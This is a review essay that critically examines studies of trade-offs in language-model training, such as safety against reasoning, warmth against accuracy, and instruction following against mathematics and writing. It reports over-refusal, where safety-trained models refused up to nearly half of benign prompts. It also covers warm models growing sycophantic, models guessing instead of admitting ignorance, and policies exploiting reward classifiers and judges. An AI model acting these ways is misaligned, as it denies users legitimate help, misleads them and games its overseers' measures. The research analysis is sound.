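In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic treated helpfulness and harmlessness as separate objectives and collected separate comparisons for each. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer in one set of conversations. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and labelled the responses for harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues then trained some policies on the helpfulness data alone and others on both sets.

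The policies trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were significantly more harmless. The two objectives conflict most clearly on dangerous requests, where training only for helpfulness favors compliance. The training combined the objectives through the preference data rather than through separate rewards with adjustable weights.

Bai, Jones and colleagues found that their training improved results on almost all the standard language tests and was compatible with training for Python programming and summarisation. But according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning from human feedback could reduce a model's ability to translate, understand texts and answer general questions. Merging models was the best remedy they tested.

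Safe RLHF (2023) provides more direct evidence because it optimises a helpfulness reward and a safety cost together, adjusting the weight on the cost during training. It did better than the moderate fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tested, so some of the apparent trade-off between helpfulness and safety came from the method of combining the objectives.

*BeaverTails* (2023), a related paper about a dataset of human safety judgements, found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and whether an answer was safe. It also reports that after Safe RLHF, Alpaca-7B, an early open model, received lower harm scores from a learned cost model on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Both results fit the view that a model can become safer without becoming much less helpful. However, helpfulness and safety can conflict strongly on dangerous requests even when their correlation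 over many kinds of answer is near zero. Part of the improvement in harm scores may also come from the policy learning to produce answers that the cost model scores well, whether or not they are safer.

Safe RLHF constrains the average cost, so very safe answers can offset dangerous ones. Later methods try to improve on this. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method balances reward against cost during generation, without changing the model's weights.

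### What safety training costs in reasoning

Reasoning models may lose more from safety training because they depend on long chains of thought that the training can disrupt. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on the same Qwen model. They fine-tuned each for five passes through 1,000 examples of harmful requests from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal follows every request with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning about the request.

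The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer, as judged by a moderation model.

| Model | Measure | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | GPQA | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| | Harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-32B | GPQA | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% |
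| | Harmful answers | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | GPQA | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% |
| | Harmful answers | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The original Qwen model scored 40.4% on GPQA and gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the prompts. Reasoning training had therefore made all three models more accurate and less safe, and DirectRefusal then removed the entire gain in accuracy. On AIME 2024, s1.1-32B solved 12 of the 30 problems before DirectRefusal and four after it.

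Huang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and accuracy seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. The results for LIMO-32B don't fit that conclusion well. SafeChain lowered the model's accuracy by eight points without making it any safer, which suggests a fault in the training data or method rather than a trade-off.

The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning on a single objective. The safety data contained no mathematics or science problems that could have maintained the models' reasoning, and DirectRefusal contained 1,000 examples of stopping after a few words of thought. The experiment is strong evidence that this kind of safety training can damage reasoning, but weak evidence about what would happen if models were rewarded for both safety and reasoning.

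Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety training damages a model's reasoning because the training text is unlike the model's own. Before fine-tuning s1.1-7B, they asked it to rewrite the safety examples in its own words. They kept the original if a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions. They then fine-tuned the model on either the original or the rewritten data. The scores are averages over four reasoning tests and three safety tests.

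| Safety data | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1% | 98.4% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the reasoning lost with DirectRefusal, while safety fell by only 3.2 points. This result is hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between reasoning and safety. The result agrees with the earlier finding in *RL's Razor* that a model forgets less when it learns from its own responses. Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning loss grew with the shift away from the model's usual text, and that as few as ten examples could teach the model to refuse.

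Even the best version scored nine points below the original model on reasoning. The safety scores depend heavily on the test. After training on R1-ACT, the model gave safe answers to an average of 98.4% of prompts across the three tests, but it gave harmful answers to about 40% of prompts from BeaverTails, with or without the rewriting. As in *Safety Tax*, the fine-tuning used only safety examples.

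Researchers at Huawei compared 32 open models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) and concluded that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety.

### Training on safety and reasoning together

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the more relevant evidence because it combines safety and reasoning rewards in the same training run. A language-model judge scored responses to harmful requests on four criteria: whether the model assessed the danger in its reasoning, whether the whole response was free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and whether the answer offered safe and useful advice. The team added these scores with equal weights. Mathematics and programming prompts had their own correctness rewards.

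They also used a one-sided form of gradient projection. When the safety and reasoning gradients conflict, it removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient and leaves the reasoning gradient unchanged. If the conflicting gradients from the earlier example now represent safety, (4, 1), and reasoning, (−1, 1), adding them improves safety at a rate of 14 but worsens reasoning at a rate of 1. The correction changes the safety gradient to (2.5, 2.5), and adding this to the reasoning gradient improves safety at a rate of 9.5 and reasoning at a rate of 2.

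These results are for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. PPO and GRPO used a single reward for whether the response was safe, and STAR-1 used supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | Safety, average | General ability, average | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 65.5 | 39.8 |
| STAR-1 | 82.8 | 61.5 | 36.1 |
| PPO, one safety reward | 83.5 | 62.1 | 31.3 |
| GRPO, one safety reward | 78.7 | 61.8 | 34.9 |
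| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 64.8 | 33.7 |

SAVeR² kept nearly all of the model's average ability, while the other methods lost three or four points. But it dropped six points on LiveCodeBench, one of the two programming tests, where GRPO with one safety reward did slightly better. Sun and colleagues' claim that SAVeR² effectively eliminates the safety tax is therefore too strong. On the other programming test, HumanEval, SAVeR² scored 90.2, compared with 89.6 for the original model and 84.8 for GRPO.

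SAVeR²'s safety advantage is also smaller than it looks, because two of the eight safety scores depend on whether the reasoning itself is safe, which SAVeR² rewards directly. Without those two, GRPO averages 94.2 and SAVeR² 97.8. Safer reasoning may matter a lot to a developer who shows it to users, but a developer who shows only the final answer will benefit less.

An ablation suggests that both the reasoning prompts and the projection helped. Removing the reasoning prompts lowered the MATH-500 score from 93.1 to 90.6 and the LiveCodeBench score from 33.7 to 30.1. Removing only the projection lowered them to 90.6 and 32.5. The LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a test of 166 problems, in which case the projection added only two correct answers.

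The mathematical guarantee behind the projection covers only the immediate effect of a small step, using gradients estimated from the training prompts, so losses on other tasks are still possible. Sun and colleagues also keep the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, to preserve more of the safety gradient, but the examples they drop may be the ones that most needed protection.

Training on the same safety data, STAR-1, lowered the MATH-500 scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by very different amounts. Sun and colleagues' model fell from 92.8 to 90.4, while s1.1-7B fell from 81.4 to 54.3 in Xie and colleagues' study. The difference could come from the models, the training settings or Xie and colleagues' limit of 5,000 tokens per response.

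Refusals of harmless requests turned out to be a bigger problem than reasoning. Sun and colleagues tested their models on three sets of benign prompts, many of which superficially resemble harmful ones:

| Training | Benign prompts refused | Safety on two tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR² without benign prompts | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with benign prompts | 22.3% | 96.1% |

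The safety scores in the main results match those of the version trained without benign prompts, so the model with the highest overall safety score refused nearly half of these harmless requests. Adding benign prompts, with rewards for recognising them and answering helpfully, more than halved the refusals but lowered the safety score by about three points. The refusal rate was still nearly five times the original model's. This comparison includes no reasoning scores.

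### A warmer tone and more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether developers can make a chatbot friendlier, an objective that seems unrelated to accuracy, without changing what it tells people. They used GPT-4o and four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

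The researchers took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten responses. This supervised training had one objective and used no reward for warmth or accuracy.

The tests covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were.

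| Questions | Increase in errors |
|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Average for the four tests, adjusted for model and task | 7.4 |
| With an expression of sadness added | 11.9 |
| With the user's incorrect belief added | 11.0 |

The abstract gives a larger range of 10 to 30 percentage points, which presumably reflects particular models or questions with added context. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), reports this as 10 to 30 *per cent* more mistakes, which is a different quantity. A rise of ten percentage points, from 10% to 20%, doubles the number of mistakes. The Indian Express headline *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors* uses the average relative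 increase, which tests with few errors to begin with raised most.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, except that the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their responses were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

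In the best control, the team trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself make models inaccurate. Using the system prompt to ask a model to be warm also increased errors, but the increases were smaller and less consistent.

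The cold control doesn't completely isolate friendliness. The instructions for the warm style included validating the user's feelings, which is close to agreeing with the user. The team checked only 50 of the rewritten messages, so some rewrites may have softened facts as well as tone. If so, part of the effect comes from teaching models to validate, and a different kind of warmth might reduce accuracy less.

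A reward for accuracy might also prevent much of the loss in accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement, but they leave open whether either method would preserve both qualities. Companies often use more elaborate training than Ibrahim and colleagues did, and the models they tested are no longer new. For example, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Indian Express.

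The result on standard tests may matter most to developers. OpenAI's offline tests also looked good before the GPT-4o update. A test of whether a model can answer a question doesn't measure whether it will contradict a sad or mistaken user.

### Models that stop admitting they don't know

A reward for correct answers can also make a model less reliable. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

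After training, the models largely stopped saying "I don't know". On word problems that have no answer because information is missing or contradictory, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. This happened because a guess with any chance of being right earns more reward on average than "I don't know", which always earns 0.

To correct this, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares each model after ordinary training and after training on the modified set of problems.

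| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

Three of the models learned to refuse, usually with a small loss in accuracy. But the Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on AMC, which is more than a minimal loss, even though that test has only 40 problems.

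The proportion of unanswerable problems acts as a weight on caution. Suppose a policy can't tell which problems are unanswerable. If their share is $u$ and the policy solves answerable problems with probability $p$, guessing earns $(1-u)p$ on average and refusing earns $u$. Refusing is better whenever

$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

With 10% unanswerable problems, the policy should refuse only if its chance of success is below 11%. The threshold rises to 43% with 30% unanswerable problems, and with 50%, the policy should refuse unless success is certain. A policy that recognises unanswerable problems can avoid this trade-off, but the calculation suggests why training on too many of them would discourage useful attempts. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45%.

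Errors in the data may also have led the model to refuse problems it could have solved. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged 87% to be good unanswerable questions. If some of the rest still had answers, training rewarded the model for refusing them.

Shi and colleagues also report that the caution spread to factual questions. On SelfAware, a set of unanswerable questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 9% to 99%. They see this as evidence that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. However, a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on this test, and all five of their tests with answerable questions were in mathematics. A fair test would also measure how often the model refuses factual questions it can answer.

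Ordinary training in this experiment used a single objective and gave no credit for refusing, so the model lost refusals as a side effect. Adding unanswerable problems trained the model on two objectives with one reward rule, and the mix of prompts set the balance between them. Most of the lost caution returned once the reward gave credit for it, so accuracy and caution conflict much less than ordinary training suggests.

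## Evidence on reasoning against writing and instruction following

The LongCat-Flash run is the most direct test of whether these abilities compete, because it rewarded all of them at once. Bai and colleagues trained the model on mathematics, programming, instruction-following and writing prompts, and compared GRPO with RDPO, which normalises and whitens the rewards before adding them. The table shows nine of their fourteen tests. A judge model rates the answers in WritingBench and both parts of ArenaHard. GuideBench measures how well a model follows field-specific guidelines.

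| Test | Before training | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 70.6 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
| ArenaHard, hard questions | 49.4 | 65.8 | 76.1 |
| WritingBench | 83.2 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 86.1 | 89.5 | 90.4 |
| GuideBench | 87.8 | 84.4 | 87.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 78.3 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| GPQA | 66.4 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.1 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 92.7 | 89.0 | 91.5 |

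RDPO raised the creative-writing score by 18.4 points with almost no loss in reasoning. Its scores on the eight tests of mathematics, science and programming stayed within 1.5 points of the starting model's.

GRPO achieved about two thirds of that gain, but it fell below the starting model on eight of the fourteen tests, including GuideBench and three of the four programming tests. A developer who had run only GRPO might have concluded that better writing costs programming skill. RDPO did better than GRPO on the writing tests and on all eight of the tests where GRPO had lost ground, so a conflict between objectives can't fully explain GRPO's losses. At least part of each loss came from the way GRPO combined the rewards, or from chance. (The HumanEval+ scores fit a test of 164 problems, on which GRPO lost six and RDPO two.)

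Bai and colleagues didn't train LongCat-Flash with GDPO, so RDPO's advantage over GRPO may come mostly from normalising each reward separately, which GDPO also does.

### The smaller model that wrote worse

Before the main run, Bai and colleagues tried the same methods on a smaller model from the same family, and its creative writing got worse. They also tested RDPO's two additions to GDPO one at a time.

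| Training | Creative writing | Hard questions | IFEval | AIME 2024 | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 12.9 | 72.6 | 59.6 | 82.9 |
| GRPO | 26.1 | 13.3 | 76.5 | 60.2 | 82.9 |
| GDPO | 24.0 | 14.0 | 78.6 | 58.5 | 83.5 |
| GDPO with quantile normalisation | 27.5 | 12.3 | 81.7 | 59.7 | 85.4 |
| GDPO with whitening | 25.2 | 13.8 | 81.3 | 60.3 | 84.2 |
| RDPO (both additions) | 21.5 | 14.4 | 83.6 | 60.4 | 85.4 |

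RDPO had the best score in the table on every test except creative writing, where it had the worst. Bai and colleagues call the results encouraging and list the six tests on which RDPO beat GDPO, but they don't comment on the fall in the creative writing score.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation if the smaller run used the same mixture of prompts, because writing had three rewards of its own. A conflict between writing and following instructions may explain part of the loss in writing. From the untrained model through GRPO and GDPO to RDPO, IFEval rises at each step and creative writing falls, much like the seesaw effect in Rubicon's rubric training, and no version got back to 30.1 on creative writing. But the version with quantile normalisation alone beat GRPO on both measures, so some of GRPO's loss in writing was avoidable, which points to misweighting.

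Over-optimisation is another possibility. The policy may have learned to score well with the preference model, the rubric judge and the length reward while ArenaHard's judge gave its stories lower scores. Separate curves for the three writing rewards would help settle this, but Bai and colleagues don't report them.

The differences between individual methods are also uncertain, because the table gives one score per method and no margin of error. Each of the two additions to GDPO raised its creative-writing score when used alone, by 3.5 and 1.2 points, but using both lowered it by 2.5 points. Whitening may act differently on quantile scores, or this may be noise. The overall decline is better supported because it appears in all five trained versions.

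The larger model may have improved because it could satisfy all the writing rewards at once, while the smaller model had to trade something off, but two models are too few to establish this.

### What the judges may be rewarding

The gains on LongCat-Flash call for some caution because models judged the writing in both training and testing. A preference model and a rubric judge supplied two of the three writing rewards, and a judge model scored the writing in the test. As with ensembles of reward models, any bias these models share can raise the test score without improving the writing. The length reward guards only against a shared bias toward longer answers.

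The other half of ArenaHard gives a reason for suspicion. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) point out in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* that this benchmark contains a lot of mathematics and coding. RDPO raised LongCat-Flash's score on the hard questions by 26.7 points but barely changed its scores on the eight tests of mathematics, science and programming. The model may have learned to explain its answers better, which would be a real improvement, or it may have learned a style that the judge prefers. Either could also be true of its creative writing, and Bai and colleagues report no human ratings that would distinguish the two.

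### Mathematics training that never rewards obedience

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) argues that models which reason better often follow instructions less well. Each of the 420 prompts in its test, MathIF, adds one to three constraints to a mathematics problem, and the problems range from school exercises to AIME. A response may have to stay under 500 words, avoid commas or end with an exact phrase, and a program checks whether it did. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 50.7% of the prompts.

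That is a poor result, but the comparison between models doesn't show a trade-off. In the published scores, models that met every constraint on more prompts also tended to be more accurate on the same math problems without constraints (a correlation of 0.77). This doesn't rule out a trade-off within each model, because differences in general ability could hide one.

Fu and colleagues also point out that few responses both solved the problem and met every constraint, but this would happen even if solving problems and meeting constraints were unrelated. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the constrained problems and met every constraint on 28%. If the two were independent, 9% of responses would do both, 19% would only meet the constraints and 23% would only solve the problem.

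Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, either by fine-tuning them on another model's reasoning, by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, or both. One version added a reward of 0.1 for using special markers around the reasoning. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Every constraint met | Mathematics, average |
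|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with the marker reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Fine-tuning halved the number of prompts, out of 420, on which the model met all the constraints. Reinforcement learning after that raised its mathematics score by almost 10 points and lowered that number by only one. The other three models met all the constraints on about 10% of prompts or fewer to begin with, and reinforcement learning alone lowered their counts by two to eight prompts.

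None of these runs rewarded the model for meeting a constraint, so forgetting is enough to explain the losses. The exception is the marker reward, which was given for one kind of formatting. With it, the 7B model recovered most of its compliance with quite different constraints, but its mathematics score was 3.6 points lower than without it. That drop could be a real effect of the reward or just variation between the two runs.

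Longer reasoning may also make a model lose track of an instruction. Fu and colleagues continued training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different limits on response length:

| Maximum tokens in training | Every constraint met | Mathematics, average |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 | 14.3% | 39.8% |

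The strictest limit made the model better at following instructions and worse at mathematics, which is consistent with a trade-off. But with a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model gained 3.9 points in mathematics and satisfied only one fewer prompt on MathIF. Raising the limit to 8,000 made it worse at following instructions and no better at mathematics.

Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's instruction-following score from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model could follow many instructions it had been ignoring. Its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Fu and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, but Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. The method also makes the model continue after it has tried to stop reasoning, so the repetition may not be the only cause of these changes.

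Models follow instructions about the reasoning itself even less often. *ReasonIF* (2025) asked open models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, to reason in a given language or format, or within a given length. Every model complied in fewer than a quarter of its reasoning traces, and compliance was lower on harder tasks. A reward that depends only on the final answer gives a policy no credit for following such instructions.

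### Rewarding constraints and correct answers in one run

If instruction following declines because nothing rewards it, adding a reward for it should help. Ren, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond the Trade-off*, using models that already reasoned well. They added up to five constraints to each of 3,000 ordinary instructions, which gave about 13,600 training prompts. They mixed these with 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions, so correct answers were rewarded on about a third of the prompts.

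Programs checked the constraints that had definite rules, such as a required format. A small classifier, trained without human labels, checked the others, such as imitating an author's style. It learned to tell whether a response was written for an instruction with the constraint or for the same instruction without it. Each program gave a score of 1 or 0, the classifier gave a probability, and the reward for a response was the average score over its constraints. GRPO then trained the policy on all the prompts. The table shows results for two 7-billion-parameter models.

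| Test | R1-Distill-Qwen, before | R1-Distill-Qwen, after | Qwen2.5-Instruct-R, before | Qwen2.5-Instruct-R, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.7 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 83.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.2 | 49.9 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 38.7 | 36.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| GPQA | 49.1 | 50.0 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Average of six general tests | 52.0 | 52.0 | 34.9 | 35.3 |

Both models followed instructions much better with no loss of general ability on average. All four AIME scores fell, though each by less than one problem out of 30. There may be a small loss in competition mathematics, but it is much smaller than the trade-off suggested by the mathematics-only training. Similarly, Nemotron-Cascade's instruction stage barely changed its AIME score.

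This experiment included no run without the mathematics and science prompts, so we can't tell how much those prompts protected reasoning. Each training response was also rewarded for either following instructions or answering correctly, never for both. A user who wants a correct proof in under 500 words needs both, but Ren and colleagues' tests mostly measure the two abilities on separate prompts.

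When the classifier scored every constraint without the programs, the IFEval score fell from 71.7 to 67.5. The score on Collie, a test with constraints unlike those in training, fell from 27.0 to 20.1, which is below the model's score of 25.2 before training. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy can exploit the classifier. Instruction following can therefore get worse even in training meant to improve it, without a competing objective.

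### Do models trained to reason write worse?

Bhaskar and colleagues compared their models with four that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics, and concluded that the mathematics models do poorly at both chat and creative writing. The table also includes the standard instruction-tuned models from the same two families. WildBench rates responses to real users' requests on a scale from −100 to 100, and the writing test uses a scale from 0 to 100.

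| Model | WildBench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −7.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −10.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo | 4.9 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −29.8 | 40.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 15.8 | 68.4 |

All four mathematics models did worse on WildBench than the standard model from their family, but three of the four did better at creative writing. Bhaskar and colleagues' conclusion about writing holds only against the models they themselves trained for chat. The models in the table differ in starting point and training data, so even the losses on WildBench may not come from the mathematics training.

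Their main experiment is more controlled. In their method, Reinforcement Learning with Model-rewarded Thinking, the policy writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a preference model scores only the answer. They trained on about 7,500 prompts from real users. For each model, they trained a matching one the same way, except that it answered without reasoning first. The Chat score is the average of three benchmarks.

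| Starting point | Chat, without reasoning | Chat, with reasoning | Writing, without reasoning | Writing, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 32.1 | 35.4 | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 31.0 | 34.7 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 35.8 | 44.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 31.8 | 39.2 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, not fine-tuned | 9.8 | 15.6 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
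| Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | 23.5 | 29.0 | 50.7 | 54.0 |

Reasoning before answering improved chat in all six pairs and creative writing in five. Nearly all of these results come from model judges, which tend to favour longer answers, and at least one of the reasoning models wrote longer answers as training went on. But on WildBench prompts, people also preferred the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with reasoning to the one without. Reasoning seems to help with open-ended tasks when the reward covers them.

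Bhaskar and colleagues report that this training preserved or improved results on MATH-500. When they trained on an equal mixture of chat and mathematics prompts, both abilities improved. This mixed training is close to the multi-reward training a developer would use, and the results show no sign of a serious conflict between the two abilities.

Instruction following did get worse. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFBench score fell from 28.2 to 20.1 over the full training, with most of the drop during fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. No reward checked whether the model met the constraints it was given, so forgetting is again enough to explain the drop.

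The choice of preference model mattered more for writing than reasoning did. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with reasoning scored 75.1 on creative writing before reinforcement learning and 80.9 after it. With ArmoRM as the preference model, the score fell to 63.3. A preference score was the only reward in that run, so a reward for mathematics can't have caused the fall. Over-optimising a weaker reward model is a better explanation.

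A stronger preference model, Skywork-V2, gave the best chat results but lowered the score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, from 61.1 to 47.7. This result contradicts Bhaskar and colleagues' claim that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat.

### Training for writing and testing other abilities

Conversely, training for better writing could damage reasoning. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, used reinforcement learning to improve models they had already fine-tuned for long-form writing. A judge compared each new text with a reference text and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Whenever the model beat a reference, the system replaced that reference with a slightly better one.

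| Model and training | Writing, average | LongBench v2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.9 | 29.6 | 71.9 |
| After writing fine-tuning | 82.2 | 27.6 | 69.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 84.5 | 31.8 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.4 | 30.2 | 66.0 |
| After writing fine-tuning | 84.0 | 28.4 | 65.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 87.3 | 32.8 | 65.0 |

Fine-tuning on writing lowered both models' scores on LongBench v2, which tests reasoning about very long documents, but reinforcement learning then raised them above their starting level. The small losses on MMLU came entirely from fine-tuning. Lei and colleagues suggest that writing a coherent long text requires a model to keep track of all the preceding text, which also helps it read long documents.

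That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. LongBench v2 questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25, and all these models score close to that. MMLU and MT-Bench, another general test, include some mathematics and programming questions, but Lei and colleagues report only overall scores. Their results show that a model can learn to write better without losing much general knowledge, but provide little evidence about the kind of reasoning that a verifier rewards.

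The writing gains are more credible than most. The evaluation used different judges from the one used in training, and training with a different judge gave almost the same average (84.3 instead of 84.5). Human raters also preferred the new models to the best fine-tuned ones in a comparison on 100 writing prompts.

When Lei and colleagues used the best available reference for every prompt from the start, the policy rarely beat the reference, and its WritingBench score dropped from 83.7 to 82.5. With references from a single competent model, the score rose to 87.0. Writing was the only objective in both runs, so a badly designed writing reward can lower writing quality on its own. A developer who saw the same drop in a mixed run might wrongly blame the mathematics training.

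### Variety and quality

Researchers also use "creativity" to mean variety, which is separate from writing quality, since a model can write the same excellent story every time or many different bad ones.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, study variety in how a model solves problems. Suppose a policy uses one correct method with probability $p_a$ and another with probability $p_b$, and $\rho$ is the total probability of a correct solution. STaR, an older approach that fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, changes the balance between them at the rate

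$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{p_a - p_b}{\rho}$$

The more common method therefore keeps becoming more common relative to the other. If the policy uses the two methods 60% and 20% of the time and is otherwise wrong, the rate is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and it grows as the gap widens. Under GRPO with a correctness reward, the rate is zero, so the two methods keep their three-to-one ratio and end up at 75% and 25% once the wrong solutions have disappeared.

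But GRPO does nothing to bring back a method that becomes rare by chance. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated this with 12 invented solutions, eight of them correct. With 16 samples per step, one solution typically came to dominate after about 4,700 steps. With 64, this didn't happen within 5,000 steps.

In this account, all eight correct solutions earn the full reward, so variety never conflicts with correctness. It still disappears, a loss that resembles forgetting. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose a second objective that rewards spreading probability over many solutions and penalises similarity among the correct ones. Like a gated reward, the penalty does not apply to wrong solutions. When they applied it to every solution, the method's safety margin, which keeps correct solutions ahead of wrong ones, fell from about 0.93 to 0.48.

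The theory assumes that each solution's probability can be adjusted separately, but in a language model all solutions share the same parameters. The simulation involved no language model and no writing, so it explains how correctness training could narrow a model's methods but is not evidence that the model's prose gets worse.

*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) measured variety and quality separately in stories. Base models, which have not been post-trained, usually write more varied text, so the team generated 12,000 examples that mix passages from a base model with passages from its post-trained version. They put markers around the base model's passages and fine-tuned the post-trained model on these examples, and it learned to insert the markers itself and switch to a freer style. The method is supervised fine-tuning, with no reward for variety.

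The table compares the standard post-trained models with the new ones. Structural variety measures how much the plots differ between stories written for the same prompt. GPT-5-mini rated coherence and relevance from 1 to 5, and a reward model trained on human preferences rated writing quality from 1 to 10.

| Model | Structural variety | Coherence | Relevance | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
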